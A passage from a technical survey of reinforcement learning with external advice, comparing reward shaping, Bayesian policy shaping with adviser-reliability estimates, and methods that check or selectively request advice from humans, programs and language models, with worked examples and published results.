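With the good adviser, all three algorithms learned faster than an unadvised learner. With the opposite one, LPIES stopped using the adviser almost at once, while the bad advice briefly distracted UPIES and RPIES. With the friendly adviser, a learner using simple exploration stayed on the lesser goal. UPIES found the real goal almost as quickly as an unadvised learner, and RPIES found it later. Satsangi and Behboudian report no result for LPIES here, but it should also find the real goal, since it gives the learner's own policy half the runs however bad that policy looks. On cart-pole and on the video game Pong, where the advice came from a trained program, the algorithms again sped up learning, but those tests included no bad advisers.

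The guarantee is sound because the algorithms never drop the learner's own policy. The projections are less certain because they depend on assumptions that Satsangi and Behboudian themselves call strong. One is that results never decline with practice, yet the scores of Kadkol and Wong's copying learners collapsed halfway through training. Another is that following the adviser does not affect how well the learner's own policy does, although the point of following a good adviser is to learn from the experience. The algorithms also accept or reject an adviser for a whole run, so if an adviser is wrong at only one junction, they must either accept that error or lose the good advice too. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest choosing separately for each action in each state, but have not tried it.

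### Advice that decides only what to explore first

All these methods weigh advice against the learner's estimates for a while. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2017) gives advice a smaller role. Its learner is a variant of R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of its surroundings by recording where each action leads and what reward it brings. R-MAX treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as if it brought the highest possible reward, so in practice it keeps heading for the nearest such action until none is left. The variant uses advice only to choose which of these actions to head for next.

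The adviser writes the advice in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "get the key and then go to the door" or "always avoid the nails". A program turns each statement into a small diagram of stages, tracks which stage the learner has reached, and ranks untried actions by a rough estimate of how many steps remain to the next stage. Actions that seem likely to break the advice are ranked last, but the learner still tries them when it has run out of others.

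In a deterministic environment where runs end and restart, this is enough to guarantee the best policy. The learner needs to try an action only once to know exactly what it does, and it continues until it has tried all of the finitely many actions it can reach. It then computes the best policy from a complete model, without further use of the advice.

This is the best answer so far to a false warning. The three corridors have 83 possible moves, counting every direction at every place, and 39 of them are in the far corridor or lead into it. If the adviser warns against that corridor, the learner tries the other 44 moves first, then goes in anyway because it does not yet know what is there.

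Toro Icarte and colleagues claimed in 2017 that a learner in a stochastic environment would end up with a nearly optimal policy whatever the advice. In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) sketch a proof only for deterministic environments. They say they expect the result for stochastic environments to hold, but that it needs further study. All their experiments were in deterministic environments.

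In one experiment, a learner moved around a room with a key, a locked door and squares covered in nails, losing 10 points for each nail square it entered. The researchers deliberately misled the learner by advising it to visit every nail. It started badly and slowly approached the best policy. Learners given sound advice, either to get the key or to get the key and go to the door, quickly found a decent policy but took longer than plain R-MAX to reach the best one. Plain R-MAX explores what is nearby, which is an efficient way to complete a model, while the advised learners passed untried squares and had to return to them.

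On larger maps, where falling into a hole took away 1,000 points and ended the run, no learner without advice reached the last door within 50,000 steps. Advice about keys and doors didn't help on its own, because the learners kept falling into holes. Adding "avoid nails and holes" gave much better results. But because of the guarantee, the method can only postpone what the adviser warns against, so a learner that eventually tries everything will, given enough time, step into every hole it can reach. The adviser's warning ought to count for more when the learner is a robot near a staircase than when it only loses points in a simulator.

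### What the guarantee leaves out

The proofs all concern the policy the learner eventually reaches. They do not limit how long a hostile adviser can delay the learner, and the corridor with a potential of −100 suggests that the delay can be long. They also assume that the learner keeps trying every action. R-MAX does this by design, but a learner with a shrinking ε may not, and advice influences where the learner goes while ε is still large.

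Deep networks weaken the guarantee further. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of shaping and related methods and examines when their guarantees still hold under common deep reinforcement learning techniques. Many deep learners store past steps and train on them repeatedly. If the potential changes after the learner has stored the extra reward, amounts from different times no longer cancel. Designers also often rescale or clip rewards to keep training stable. For example, three moves uphill worth 1 each and one drop of 3 cancel, apart from a little discounting, but if the designer clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the same circuit earns 2, so the learner can again gain reward by repeating it. Bahrpeyma also considers it unresolved how fast a shaping signal can change without destabilizing the learner.

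The most serious limit of this view is that it assumes the task's reward is right. In Krening and Feigh's rescue game, the reward slightly favours the route past the radiation leak. An adviser who uses potentials adds the same amount to both routes, so the learner will end up on the dangerous route whatever the adviser does. PIES ends up there too, but later, because it follows the adviser until ξ reaches zero. A designer who wants the adviser to correct the reward has to let advice change the best policy and find another protection against bad advice.

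## The view that the learner should estimate how reliable its adviser is

One protection against wrong or harmful advice is to weigh it by how often the adviser is right. The learner then relies heavily on an adviser who is right nine times in ten and ignores one who guesses. The designer does not have to restrict what the adviser may say or set a time when its influence ends. However, the learner needs an estimate of the adviser's reliability. That estimate can be difficult to obtain, and a single number leaves out relevant information.

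### From labels to probabilities

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues set out the standard method, Advise, in *Policy Shaping* (2013). The adviser labels the learner's actions "right" or "wrong", and Advise uses these labels as evidence about which action is best, so the designer does not have to find a suitable reward size for them by trial and error. Griffith and colleagues assume that the adviser knows the best action but that noise corrupts some labels, so that each label is correct with probability C, regardless of the state or earlier labels.

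Suppose an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is good, the chance of getting those labels is C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is bad, the chance is (1 − C)^r C^w. For a learner with no prior opinion, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the action is good equal to the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. Dividing everything by C^w (1 − C)^w leaves only the difference Δ = r − w:

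P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, the probability that the action is good is 0.80 after one net "right" label, 0.94 after two and 0.985 after three. Ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones also give 0.94. Each net "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here.

Griffith and colleagues used a stronger version in their experiments, which assumes that every state has exactly one best action. Praise for one action then counts against the others, and the probability that action a is best is proportional to

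C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over all other actions j)

Dividing by a factor common to all the actions reduces this to (C/(1 − C))^Δ(s,a). With C = 0.8, four actions and a single "right" label, the labelled action has a weight of 4 and the others have 1 each, so the labelled action's probability is 57 per cent. Without the assumption, the labelled action would have a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.5 each, and its probability would be 35 per cent.

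The learner also has an opinion of its own, π_R, the probability it gives each action on the strength of the rewards it has seen. Advise multiplies the two opinions and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

π ∝ π_R × π_F

where π_F is the opinion based on labels. If the learner prefers the first of two actions by 70 to 30 and the adviser has praised the second once, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the learner takes the second action 63 per cent of the time. Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources that err independently.

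Labels can override the learner's estimates of reward without changing them. In Krening and Feigh's rescue game, an adviser who kept labelling the route past the radiation leak "wrong" could keep the learner off that route.

By the same formula, an adviser known to be usually wrong is still useful. With C = 0.2, a "right" label lowers the probability that an action is good to 0.2, and a "wrong" label raises it to 0.8. Three "wrong" labels from this adviser are as good as three "right" ones from an adviser with C = 0.8. Only an adviser with C = 0.5 gives the learner no information. A usually wrong adviser is this useful only because there are two possible answers. If an adviser instead suggests one of four actions and always suggests a bad one, the learner can rule out that action but still has three left.

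### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, on a 5 × 5 grid, the learner had to eat two pellets while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4 × 4 grid, it had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. The learner gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for every step. The adviser was a simulated oracle based on a person's list of the best action in each state. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers subtracted 10 points from all but one, so that each state had a single best action, as Advise assumes.

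The underlying learner used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value. It estimates π_R by sampling from these distributions and counting how often each action has the highest value. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with ordinary reward shaping and two other ways of using the same labels. Action Biasing adds a bonus to praised actions when the learner chooses, and Control Sharing sometimes chooses the action from the labels alone. They varied both C and the likelihood L that the adviser comments on a given action, and averaged results over 500 runs of 300 episodes. The table gives the gain in total reward as a share of the maximum possible. Zero means the learner did as well as one without advice, and a negative figure means it did worse.

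| Setting | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
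| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The published table swaps the L and C values of the two middle settings, so "reduced consistency" appears above C = 1. The names seem to be right, since the paper attributes the worst result, −2.87, to inconsistent labels. If the printed values are right instead, those two settings should be swapped.

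Advise did best in six of the eight cases. In Frogger with reduced consistency, Action Biasing beat it by less than the margin of error. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, Action Biasing did clearly better than Advise, and Reward Shaping did slightly better. Griffith and colleagues suggest that labels were frequent enough there for Action Biasing's excessive influence to help push the agent towards the goal.

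The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because it received the true value of C, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods by hand for perfect labels and did not retune them. They reply that no one could have worked out the other methods' parameters from C, and they found that the best bonus for Action Biasing changed with the quality of the labels. The parameters also depended on the size of the task. In a 6 × 6 Frogger with four cars and 33,360 states, Advise still beat the unadvised learner over 50,000 episodes, while the other three methods made almost no difference because their influence faded too early.

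A further experiment tested how Advise performs when its estimate of C is wrong. The labels were right 80 per cent of the time, and the learner assumed 55, 80 or 100 per cent. With an estimate of 0.55, the learner did about as well as one without advice, because each label multiplied the odds by only 1.2. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the true value. This is plausible when errors are random, because the majority of five labels is right 94 per cent of the time when C = 0.8, and an overconfident learner acts on the majority sooner. Griffith and colleagues warn that, in general, overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare, and they recommend using the closest overestimate. But a designer can follow that recommendation only if the true value is already roughly known.

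### One mistake, many labels

Advise is most vulnerable when the adviser repeats a mistake. Suppose a learner is 90 per cent sure which of two actions is right, and an adviser with C = 0.8 has praised the other one three times. Each label multiplies the odds of the wrong action by 4, without limit. After three labels, the wrong action has a weight of 0.1 × 4³ = 6.4 against 0.9 for the right one, so the learner takes it with probability 0.88. After five, even a learner that was 99.9 per cent sure would choose either action with about equal probability.

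If the errors were independent, the learner would be right to defer to its adviser, since an adviser with C = 0.8 makes three mistakes in a row only once in 125 times. But if the error follows a pattern, the three labels amount to one piece of evidence, and a learner that counted them once would choose the right action 69 per cent of the time.

In the corridors, this can trap even a learner that knows the true value of every action. Suppose the adviser is wrong only at the junction and labels every step. The learner uses Boltzmann exploration, a common rule that weights each action by e raised to its value (divided by a "temperature", here 1). A step into the dead end is worth only 0.16 less than the best action, because the learner can turn round at once, so the learner takes it 45 per cent of the time. The adviser praises that step and then, correctly, praises the step back. With C = 0.8,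 the chance of entering the dead end rises to 77 per cent on the next visit to the junction, then to 93 and 98 per cent if the learner keeps entering it. In about three cases out of ten, the learner never reaches an exit on its first run. More experience of the reward would not help, because its values are already correct.

A more accurate estimate of C makes this worse, because the adviser's excellent record elsewhere gives its one repeated mistake more weight. A learner that used this adviser's C of about 0.98 would multiply the odds by 40 or more at each label, and its chance of never leaving would be about 44 per cent.

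Random errors do far less damage. Even if each label has only a 60 per cent chance of being right (C = 0.6), the majority of 25 labels is right about 85 per cent of the time. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning on three tasks from feedback with up to 40 per cent noise. Griffith and colleagues argue that, for any C other than 0.5, enough labels will show the learner the best policy with certainty, but this is true only if the errors are independent.

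A NIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping* worried that people may be inconsistent in systematic ways. For example, someone training a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The authors replied that Advise only guides exploration, and that the learned policy takes over once the labels stop. This partly answers the objection, but old labels stay in Δ. The learner has to become sure enough to outweigh them, which Bayesian Q-learning allows as evidence builds up. An adviser who does not stop can keep adding labels that the learner must outweigh.

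### Human advisers and their silences

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games played by the researchers and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The learner then played 1,000 games using each volunteer's labels as fixed advice. The researchers set C to 0.7 for every volunteer and used the version of the formula that allows several good actions in a state.

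They expected people to do worse than a simulated adviser, but people did better. On one board, the average score over the 1,000 games was 426 without advice, 444 with the simulated adviser and 462 with people. On a harder board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated adviser was built around a single way to win and labelled every departure from it "wrong", including moves that also won, while people accepted different ways of winning. The simulated adviser's mistakes were systematic because they came from the assumption that there is one right answer, which Griffith and colleagues had kept true by adjusting the rewards.

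The volunteers said nothing about roughly 30 per cent of the actions. Treating silence as "good" improved the learner's scores, and it remained the better interpretation even when the researchers had told the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. The quality of play in the videos may explain much of this. The games were far better than random play, so in a separate check, labelling every action "good" worked significantly better than labelling every action "bad". A beginner's own moves would be worse, and treating silence as "good" could then label mistakes as good moves. When the researchers told volunteers to keep silent about acceptable moves, the labels became less useful, with scores of 447 and 371.

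The study shows that people's labels can help when the learner assumes a moderate C, but the researchers did not measure how often the labels were right. In the mountain car trial mentioned earlier, people were right only about half the time, so a learner that assumed a C of 0.7 would have treated noise as evidence. Cederborg and colleagues also concede in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

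### When no state comes up twice

Counting labels works only if the learner returns to the same states. A robot arm with continuous joint angles practically never does, so Δ is zero almost everywhere and Advise has nothing to say. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that estimates the probability y that an action is good, including in states that no one has labelled. C enters through the training objective. For a label h, which is 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the network learns to maximise the likelihood

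y C^h (1 − C)^(1−h) + (1 − y) C^(1−h) (1 − C)^h

Suppose the network is 99 per cent sure that an action is good and the adviser calls it "wrong". Ordinary training would impose a penalty of 4.6, the negative logarithm of 0.01. With C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, set to 0.8, the likelihood of this label is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.206, and the penalty is only 1.6. One contrary label therefore cannot ruin a well-supported estimate. Deep Policy Shaping multiplies the network's output by the learner's own policy, as Advise does. The designer must also choose how quickly the network's influence fades, to limit the damage if it has memorised wrong labels, so the method again depends on a schedule.

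The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that earned a reward for holding its tip close to a target. The adviser was a trained program, and they flipped a share of its labels at random. Averaged over 100 randomly chosen settings, the advised learner's total reward was 16 per cent above that of an unadvised learner when every label was right, 4 per cent above when 75 per cent were right, and 2 per cent below when 60 per cent were right. The last two differences were not statistically significant. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer paper by the same researchers, adds that with the best of ten settings the gain was 15 per cent when 75 per cent of labels were right and 6 per cent when 60 per cent were right, though the 6 per cent gain was not significant. In every test the researchers gave the learner the true C, so the results do not show what a wrong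 estimate would do.

### Advisers who state their own doubt

The adviser could supply the reliability figure. *Policy Shaping* notes that feedback consistency is not the adviser's confidence, but an adviser may know where its advice is less reliable. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed a way to use this knowledge, which Dagenais and David (2025) applied in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*. They write each piece of advice as an opinion in subjective logic, which divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The uncertainty, u, can come from the adviser or from a rule, such as one that raises u with the adviser's distance from the place the advice is about. With a distance rule, the learner can trust the same adviser more in some places than in others, which a single C does not allow.

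The test task was Frozen Lake, in which the learner crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The learner at first gives each of its four moves a probability of 0.25. Suppose an adviser recommends the goal square with an uncertainty (u) of 0.5, so that the opinion has a belief of 0.5 and no disbelief. From a neighbouring square, the learner then moves to the goal with a probability of about 0.35. That probability would be 0.57 with u = 0 and would stay at 0.25 with u = 1. A warning with u = 0 reduces the probability of the move to zero, so the learner could not discover that a false warning was wrong.

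On a 12 × 12 grid, an unadvised learner collected a total reward of 698 over 10,000 episodes. Advice from a human on 10 per cent of the squares raised this to 9,768 when the uncertainty attached to the advice, u, was 0, to 6,121 when u was 0.4 and to 1,126 when u was 0.8. At u = 0.6 and above, the difference from the unadvised learner was not significant. But the adviser was one of the researchers and had full information about the grid, and the researchers set u themselves. The experiment therefore measured how much attaching doubt to sound advice reduces its benefit. It did not test whether an adviser's doubts coincide with its mistakes, and the method can help with bad advice only if they do. An adviser who is confidently wrong, or lying, would state a low u.

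### Working out C along the way

A learner that cannot rely on the designer or the adviser for C, the figure for how often the adviser is right, can estimate it by comparing the adviser's labels with its own experience. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extended Advise in this way, and Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) developed the idea further in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. Their learner uses the current C and its own policy to estimate how likely an action is to be the best. It then uses that probability to update C, and repeats the two steps.

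Suppose there are two actions, the learner is 90 per cent sure that one of them is best, and the adviser has labelled that action "right" three times and "wrong" once. The learner first sets C, its estimate of the adviser's reliability, to 0.5, which gives the labels no weight. The expected number of correct labels is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 out of 4, so the new C is 0.70. With that C, the labels make the learner 98 per cent sure, which raises C to 0.74, where it roughly settles. The learner repeats this for each action it takes and keeps a running average of C for each adviser.

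Yamagata and colleagues tested this on Pac-Man with eight simulated advisers whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The learner's estimates converged to the true values, and it did better than both an unadvised learner and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every adviser. When there was only one adviser, a true C of 0.2 helped about as much as 0.8, as the formula predicts. A learner that always assumed C = 0.8 did very badly when the adviser's true C was different.

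All this depends on the learner's own view being roughly right. In the reverse case, the learner is 90 per cent sure that the action is bad, but the action is good and the adviser has praised it three times and criticised it once. The same calculation settles at a C of about 0.26. The learner has mistakenly concluded that the adviser is usually wrong, so it now treats praise as evidence that an action is bad and criticism as evidence that it is good. A learner at the junction that knows only the near exit is in this position, because the adviser's label of "wrong" for that exit contradicts everything the learner has seen.

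Yamagata and colleagues reduce this danger by giving a comparison more weight where the learner's action values are large, reasoning that values start at zero and grow with experience. This protects a complete beginner, whose values are all still zero, but not the learner at the junction, which has found one reward and would count that as knowledge of the whole choice. Several advisers can help, because the learner can check them against one another. If advisers with C of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 all praise an action and a known liar with C of 0.3 criticises it, the odds in the action's favour are 126 to 1. But if several of them share a misconception, their agreement misleads the learner.

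Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over each adviser's reliability, C, so that a few labels do not produce a confident estimate. On Pac-Man, their learner did well with true values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while one that assumed 0.8 did poorly whenever that was wrong. A learner given the correct value in advance still did better than one that had to estimate it.

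Their learner also chooses which of its actions the advisers should label, picking those whose merit it is least sure about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 61 per cent of the time without advice, 80 per cent with labels on random actions and 89 per cent with labels on the uncertain ones. The labels that help the learner most concern actions it cannot yet judge, so they are also the least useful for judging whether an adviser is reliable. These experiments, which used simulated advisers, do not examine this tension.

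In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz estimate how far to trust each "right" or "wrong" label, instead of using a single figure per adviser, because errors often depend on the situation. A camera that guides a robot, for example, loses sight of an object when the robot's arm is in the way. Their method, REPaIR, takes the highest total reward from any run in which the label occurred and rescales it so that the worst total on record is 0 and the best is 1. The learner's trust in a "right" label is this rescaled number, and its trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus the number. REPaIR keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and ignores the rest.

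In a simulated task of sorting objects into two bins, the researchers made all labels correct in a chosen share of the states and wrong in the rest. They compared Advise plus REPaIR, with C fixed at 0.8, against Advise alone at ten values of C. When labels were right in 40 per cent of the states, Advise plus REPaIR beat all ten. When labels were right in every state, it beat six and lost to three. It beat an unadvised learner only when labels were right in at least 60 per cent of the states. In a trial with a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup, the learner with REPaIR collected slightly more reward than one with C = 0.8 and much more than one with C = 0.2, but each had only five runs and the differences were not significant.

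REPaIR has the same difficulty at the junction. Suppose the learner has reached the near exit, for a total of 5, and has once walked to the blank wall, for a total of 0. The adviser correctly labels the step towards the near exit "wrong". Since 5 is the best total so far, trust in the label is zero, and REPaIR changes it to "right". Once the learner has found the far exit, the best total is 10 and trust in the same label is 0.5. With the thresholds that the researchers used for Advise, that is enough for REPaIR to keep the label, but by then the learner no longer needs the warning.

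## The view that each piece of advice should be checked before it is followed

A learner can judge each piece of advice instead of relying on a single estimate of the adviser's reliability. It compares the advised action with what it knows about the other actions in the same state, and follows the advice only if the comparison is favourable. Suppose an adviser is wrong only at one junction in a maze. A single estimate of reliability cannot protect the learner there, but a learner that has already walked all three corridors can reject advice to enter the dead end without any record of the adviser's mistakes. It can still use the same adviser's advice everywhere else.

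Checking each piece of advice is particularly suitable when the adviser is a language model. A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, and it tends to repeat the same mistake when asked again, so a learner gains little by asking several times and taking the most common answer.

Checking involves deciding whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it. An unnecessary question wastes only the adviser's time or the money spent on a call to a language model, but following a bad answer can be much worse for the learner.

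### Asking when unsure

The simplest policy is for the learner to ask for advice when it is unsure what to do. *Ask-AC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier versions. In Amir and colleagues' version, the learner asks when the gap between its highest and lowest action values falls below a threshold. In da Silva and colleagues' version, it asks when its estimates of the values vary by more than a threshold.

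At the junction, a learner that knows only the near exit values that direction at 4.85 and the two long corridors at zero. The gap is large, so under Amir's rule it does not ask for advice, although this is where it most needs it. Under Da Silva's rule it would probably ask, because the rule requires several estimates of each value, and these usually disagree about places the learner has not explored. Liu and colleagues object to both rules because the right threshold depends on the size of the rewards, and a designer can find it only by extensive testing.

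In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty to decide when a trained policy should consult a language model. Their method, ASK, runs the policy's network 100 times at each step, switching off a random fifth of its units each time, and measures how uncertain the resulting choices are. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, ASK describes the situation to a Qwen model, tells it which action the policy prefers, and carries out any valid action the model returns.

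ASK did not consistently improve results on Frozen Lake maps of the same size as those used in training. On the 8 × 8 maps, the policy alone scored 0.79, and adding a model with 3 billion parameters lowered the score to 0.71. ASK did better on transfer tasks, where it reached 0.95.

The best threshold depended heavily on the adviser. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed thresholds above 0.9 to keep them from interfering too often. With a 72-billion-parameter model on 7 × 7 maps, the best threshold was 0.12, so the policy asked at nearly every step and still scored 0.89. ASK does not check the answers, so a poor adviser requires a threshold that makes questions rare. In effect, the designer sets the threshold by estimating how reliable the adviser is overall.

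A follow-up, *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), tested the method in tasks where the policy sees only its immediate surroundings. The language model almost always suggested the action the policy already preferred, so asking it was nearly useless. The researchers then gave the model a partial map, the positions visited and the recent actions. Success rose from 53 to 70 per cent in a task with four connected rooms, and from 89 to 93 per cent in one with a key and a door. Choosing when to ask is therefore of little use if the adviser lacks the information to answer. Even with the added information, the model changed the policy's action on only 1 or 2 per cent of steps.

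### Learning when to ask

Liu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a decision the learner makes for itself. In Ask-AC, a small network chooses between "ask" and "act" at every step. If it chooses "ask", the learner carries out the adviser's action and receives the reward that follows. As with any other action, the learner asks less often if asking leads to poor rewards.

The learner also trains its own policy to copy each answer, and trains the asking network not to ask again in the same state. Otherwise, it might learn to depend on the adviser. But this training would make it ask too little if its surroundings changed, so Liu and colleagues added a mechanism that compares the reward the learner expected with the reward it got. When the gap between the two rises sharply, the mechanism picks the states with the largest gaps, up to 10 per cent of those recently visited, and trains the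 learner to ask there.

Across eight tasks with trained programs as advisers, Ask-AC needed about 20% as many steps as an unadvised learner to reach its best performance, while a learner that received advice at every step needed about 24%. Ask-AC asked 11.5% as many questions as the constantly advised learner.

To test Ask-AC with a worse adviser, the researchers replaced some answers with random actions. Ask-AC matched or beat an unadvised learner when more than 40 per cent of the answers were accurate. This result overstates the method's robustness for two reasons. A random action is sometimes right, so in a task with four actions, an adviser that answers properly 40 per cent of the time and at random otherwise is right about 55 per cent of the time. The test also used the weaker of the paper's two basic learning algorithms, which scored 94 on a moon-landing task where the stronger one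 scored 264, so the advised learner had a low standard to meet.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Ask-AC does not check whether an answer is correct. As in the view that experience will correct bad advice, the learner finds out by following the answer, but by then it has copied that answer into its policy. Copying also makes the learner ask less often, whether the answer was good or bad. If bad advice leads to unexpectedly low rewards, the mechanism for spotting errors may prompt the learner to ask the same adviser again.

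In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the learner can ask an adviser for suggestions but does not have to follow them. Each question carries a penalty, and the number of questions is limited. The learner already knows how its surroundings work but cannot see everything, such as where a moving target is, so it treats each suggestion as evidence about what it cannot see. To interpret a suggestion, it assumes that the adviser picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the action's value and λ measures the adviser's quality. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 1 picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, so it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The learner estimates λ as it goes along.

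In one of their tasks, the learner chases a target. Without advice it scored −10.7. Obeying every suggestion from a poor adviser (λ = 1) lowered its score to −13.7, while weighing the same adviser's suggestions as evidence raised it to −8.0. However, weighing advice this way requires a model of the surroundings and correct action values, which a learner starting from scratch does not have.

### The execution certificate

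A beginner can check advice only against its own rough estimates. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint, set out a way to do this. For every action a in a state s, the learner keeps a lower bound L(s,a) and an upper bound U(s,a) on its value. In their main experiments, these come from a group of estimators. Where the estimators disagree, the bounds are far apart. The learner may carry out an advised action a_c only if

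L(s,a_c) ≥ max U(s,a) − ε

where the maximum runs over all the actions in the state and ε is a tolerance that the designer chooses. This test is the execution certificate. It compares the worst plausible value of the advised action with the best plausible value of any action.

Suppose that a learner at the junction has these bounds, and ε is 0.5:

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
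| Towards the far exit | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Into the dead end | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Towards the near exit | 4.8 | 4.9 |

The highest upper bound is 8.3, so an advised action needs a lower bound of at least 7.8 to pass. The step towards the near exit fails and the other two steps pass. If the bounds are correct, an action that passes is worth at most ε less than the best action. This is because the best action is worth no more than the highest upper bound, which is at most ε above the advised action's lower bound.

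The step into the dead end passes the first test because a single visit loses little reward. But if the adviser repeated the advice every time, the discounted losses would add up to 8.18, the full value of the far exit. Shihab and colleagues therefore add a second test. By the learner's average estimates, the advised action must be worth at least as much as the action the learner would have taken on its own. The dead end is worth about 8.0 and the far exit 8.2, so a learner that would have headed for the far exit ignores the advice.

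The two tests together are strict. The certificate's maximum includes the advised action, so that action's bounds can be no more than ε apart, and the learner rejects much good advice about actions it has not yet tried. The second test is nearly as restrictive. If the learner was already going to take the action it rates highest, advice can replace it only with an action rated equally high. Advice can change more when the learner was about to explore at random. The researchers' simulations of possible questions are consistent with this. The adviser's answer almost never changed what the learner would do, and more than half the time it named the action the learner already rated highest.

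Other recent designs also keep the check separate from the advice. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a language-model agent that extracts the advised action from the adviser's message and then, without looking at the message, estimates how good the resulting state would be, so a persuasive argument cannot influence the estimate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) proposes having a language model suggest several treatments and a separate program, trained on past patients' records, rank them by cautious estimates of the outcome. The program can choose only among the suggestions, so it cannot pick the best treatment if the language model leaves it out.

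### Deciding whether an answer is worth its price

Shihab and colleagues apply the same caution to asking. Before each question, the learner predicts which answers the adviser might give and how likely each one is, based on earlier answers. For each possible answer, it works out what it would do after applying the tests and how much reward would follow. The average of these rewards, minus the reward it expects without asking, is the estimated value of the question, Δ. The learner asks only if

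Δ − β ≥ c

where c is the price of the question and β is a safety margin for errors in the estimate.

For example, suppose the learner's own action is worth 0.50. It estimates a 40 per cent chance that the adviser will name an action worth 0.60 that passes the tests, and a 60 per cent chance that it will reject the answer. The question is worth 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.04. If the margin is 0.01 and asking reduces the learner's reward by 0.02, the learner asks. Bad answers do not reduce the value of the question, because the learner expects to reject them.

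In a small simulated task where the researchers knew the right actions, a learner that valued each answer as if it would always obey accepted unsafe advice at a rate of 0.201. When it instead valued what it would actually do after the answer, the rate fell to 0.093 with the same number of questions. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) applies a similar principle to a language-model agent, which consults a critic only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost.

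To set β, Shihab and colleagues copied the simulator's state, ran it forward with and without an answer, and recorded the difference between the question's estimated and measured values. This would not work with a robot in a real kitchen, which cannot be returned to exactly the same state.

### Selective asking on BabyAI

The main experiments used BabyAI, a collection of small grid tasks with written instructions. In GoToObj and GoToLocal, the learner must go to a named object. The advisers were two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and each result is an average over 20 repetitions of 60 runs. The table shows results for the smaller model. Question counts are totals over the 60 runs.

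| Method | GoToObj: return | GoToObj: questions | GoToLocal: return | GoToLocal: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask and obey | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Selective, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Selective, margin set from simulations | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

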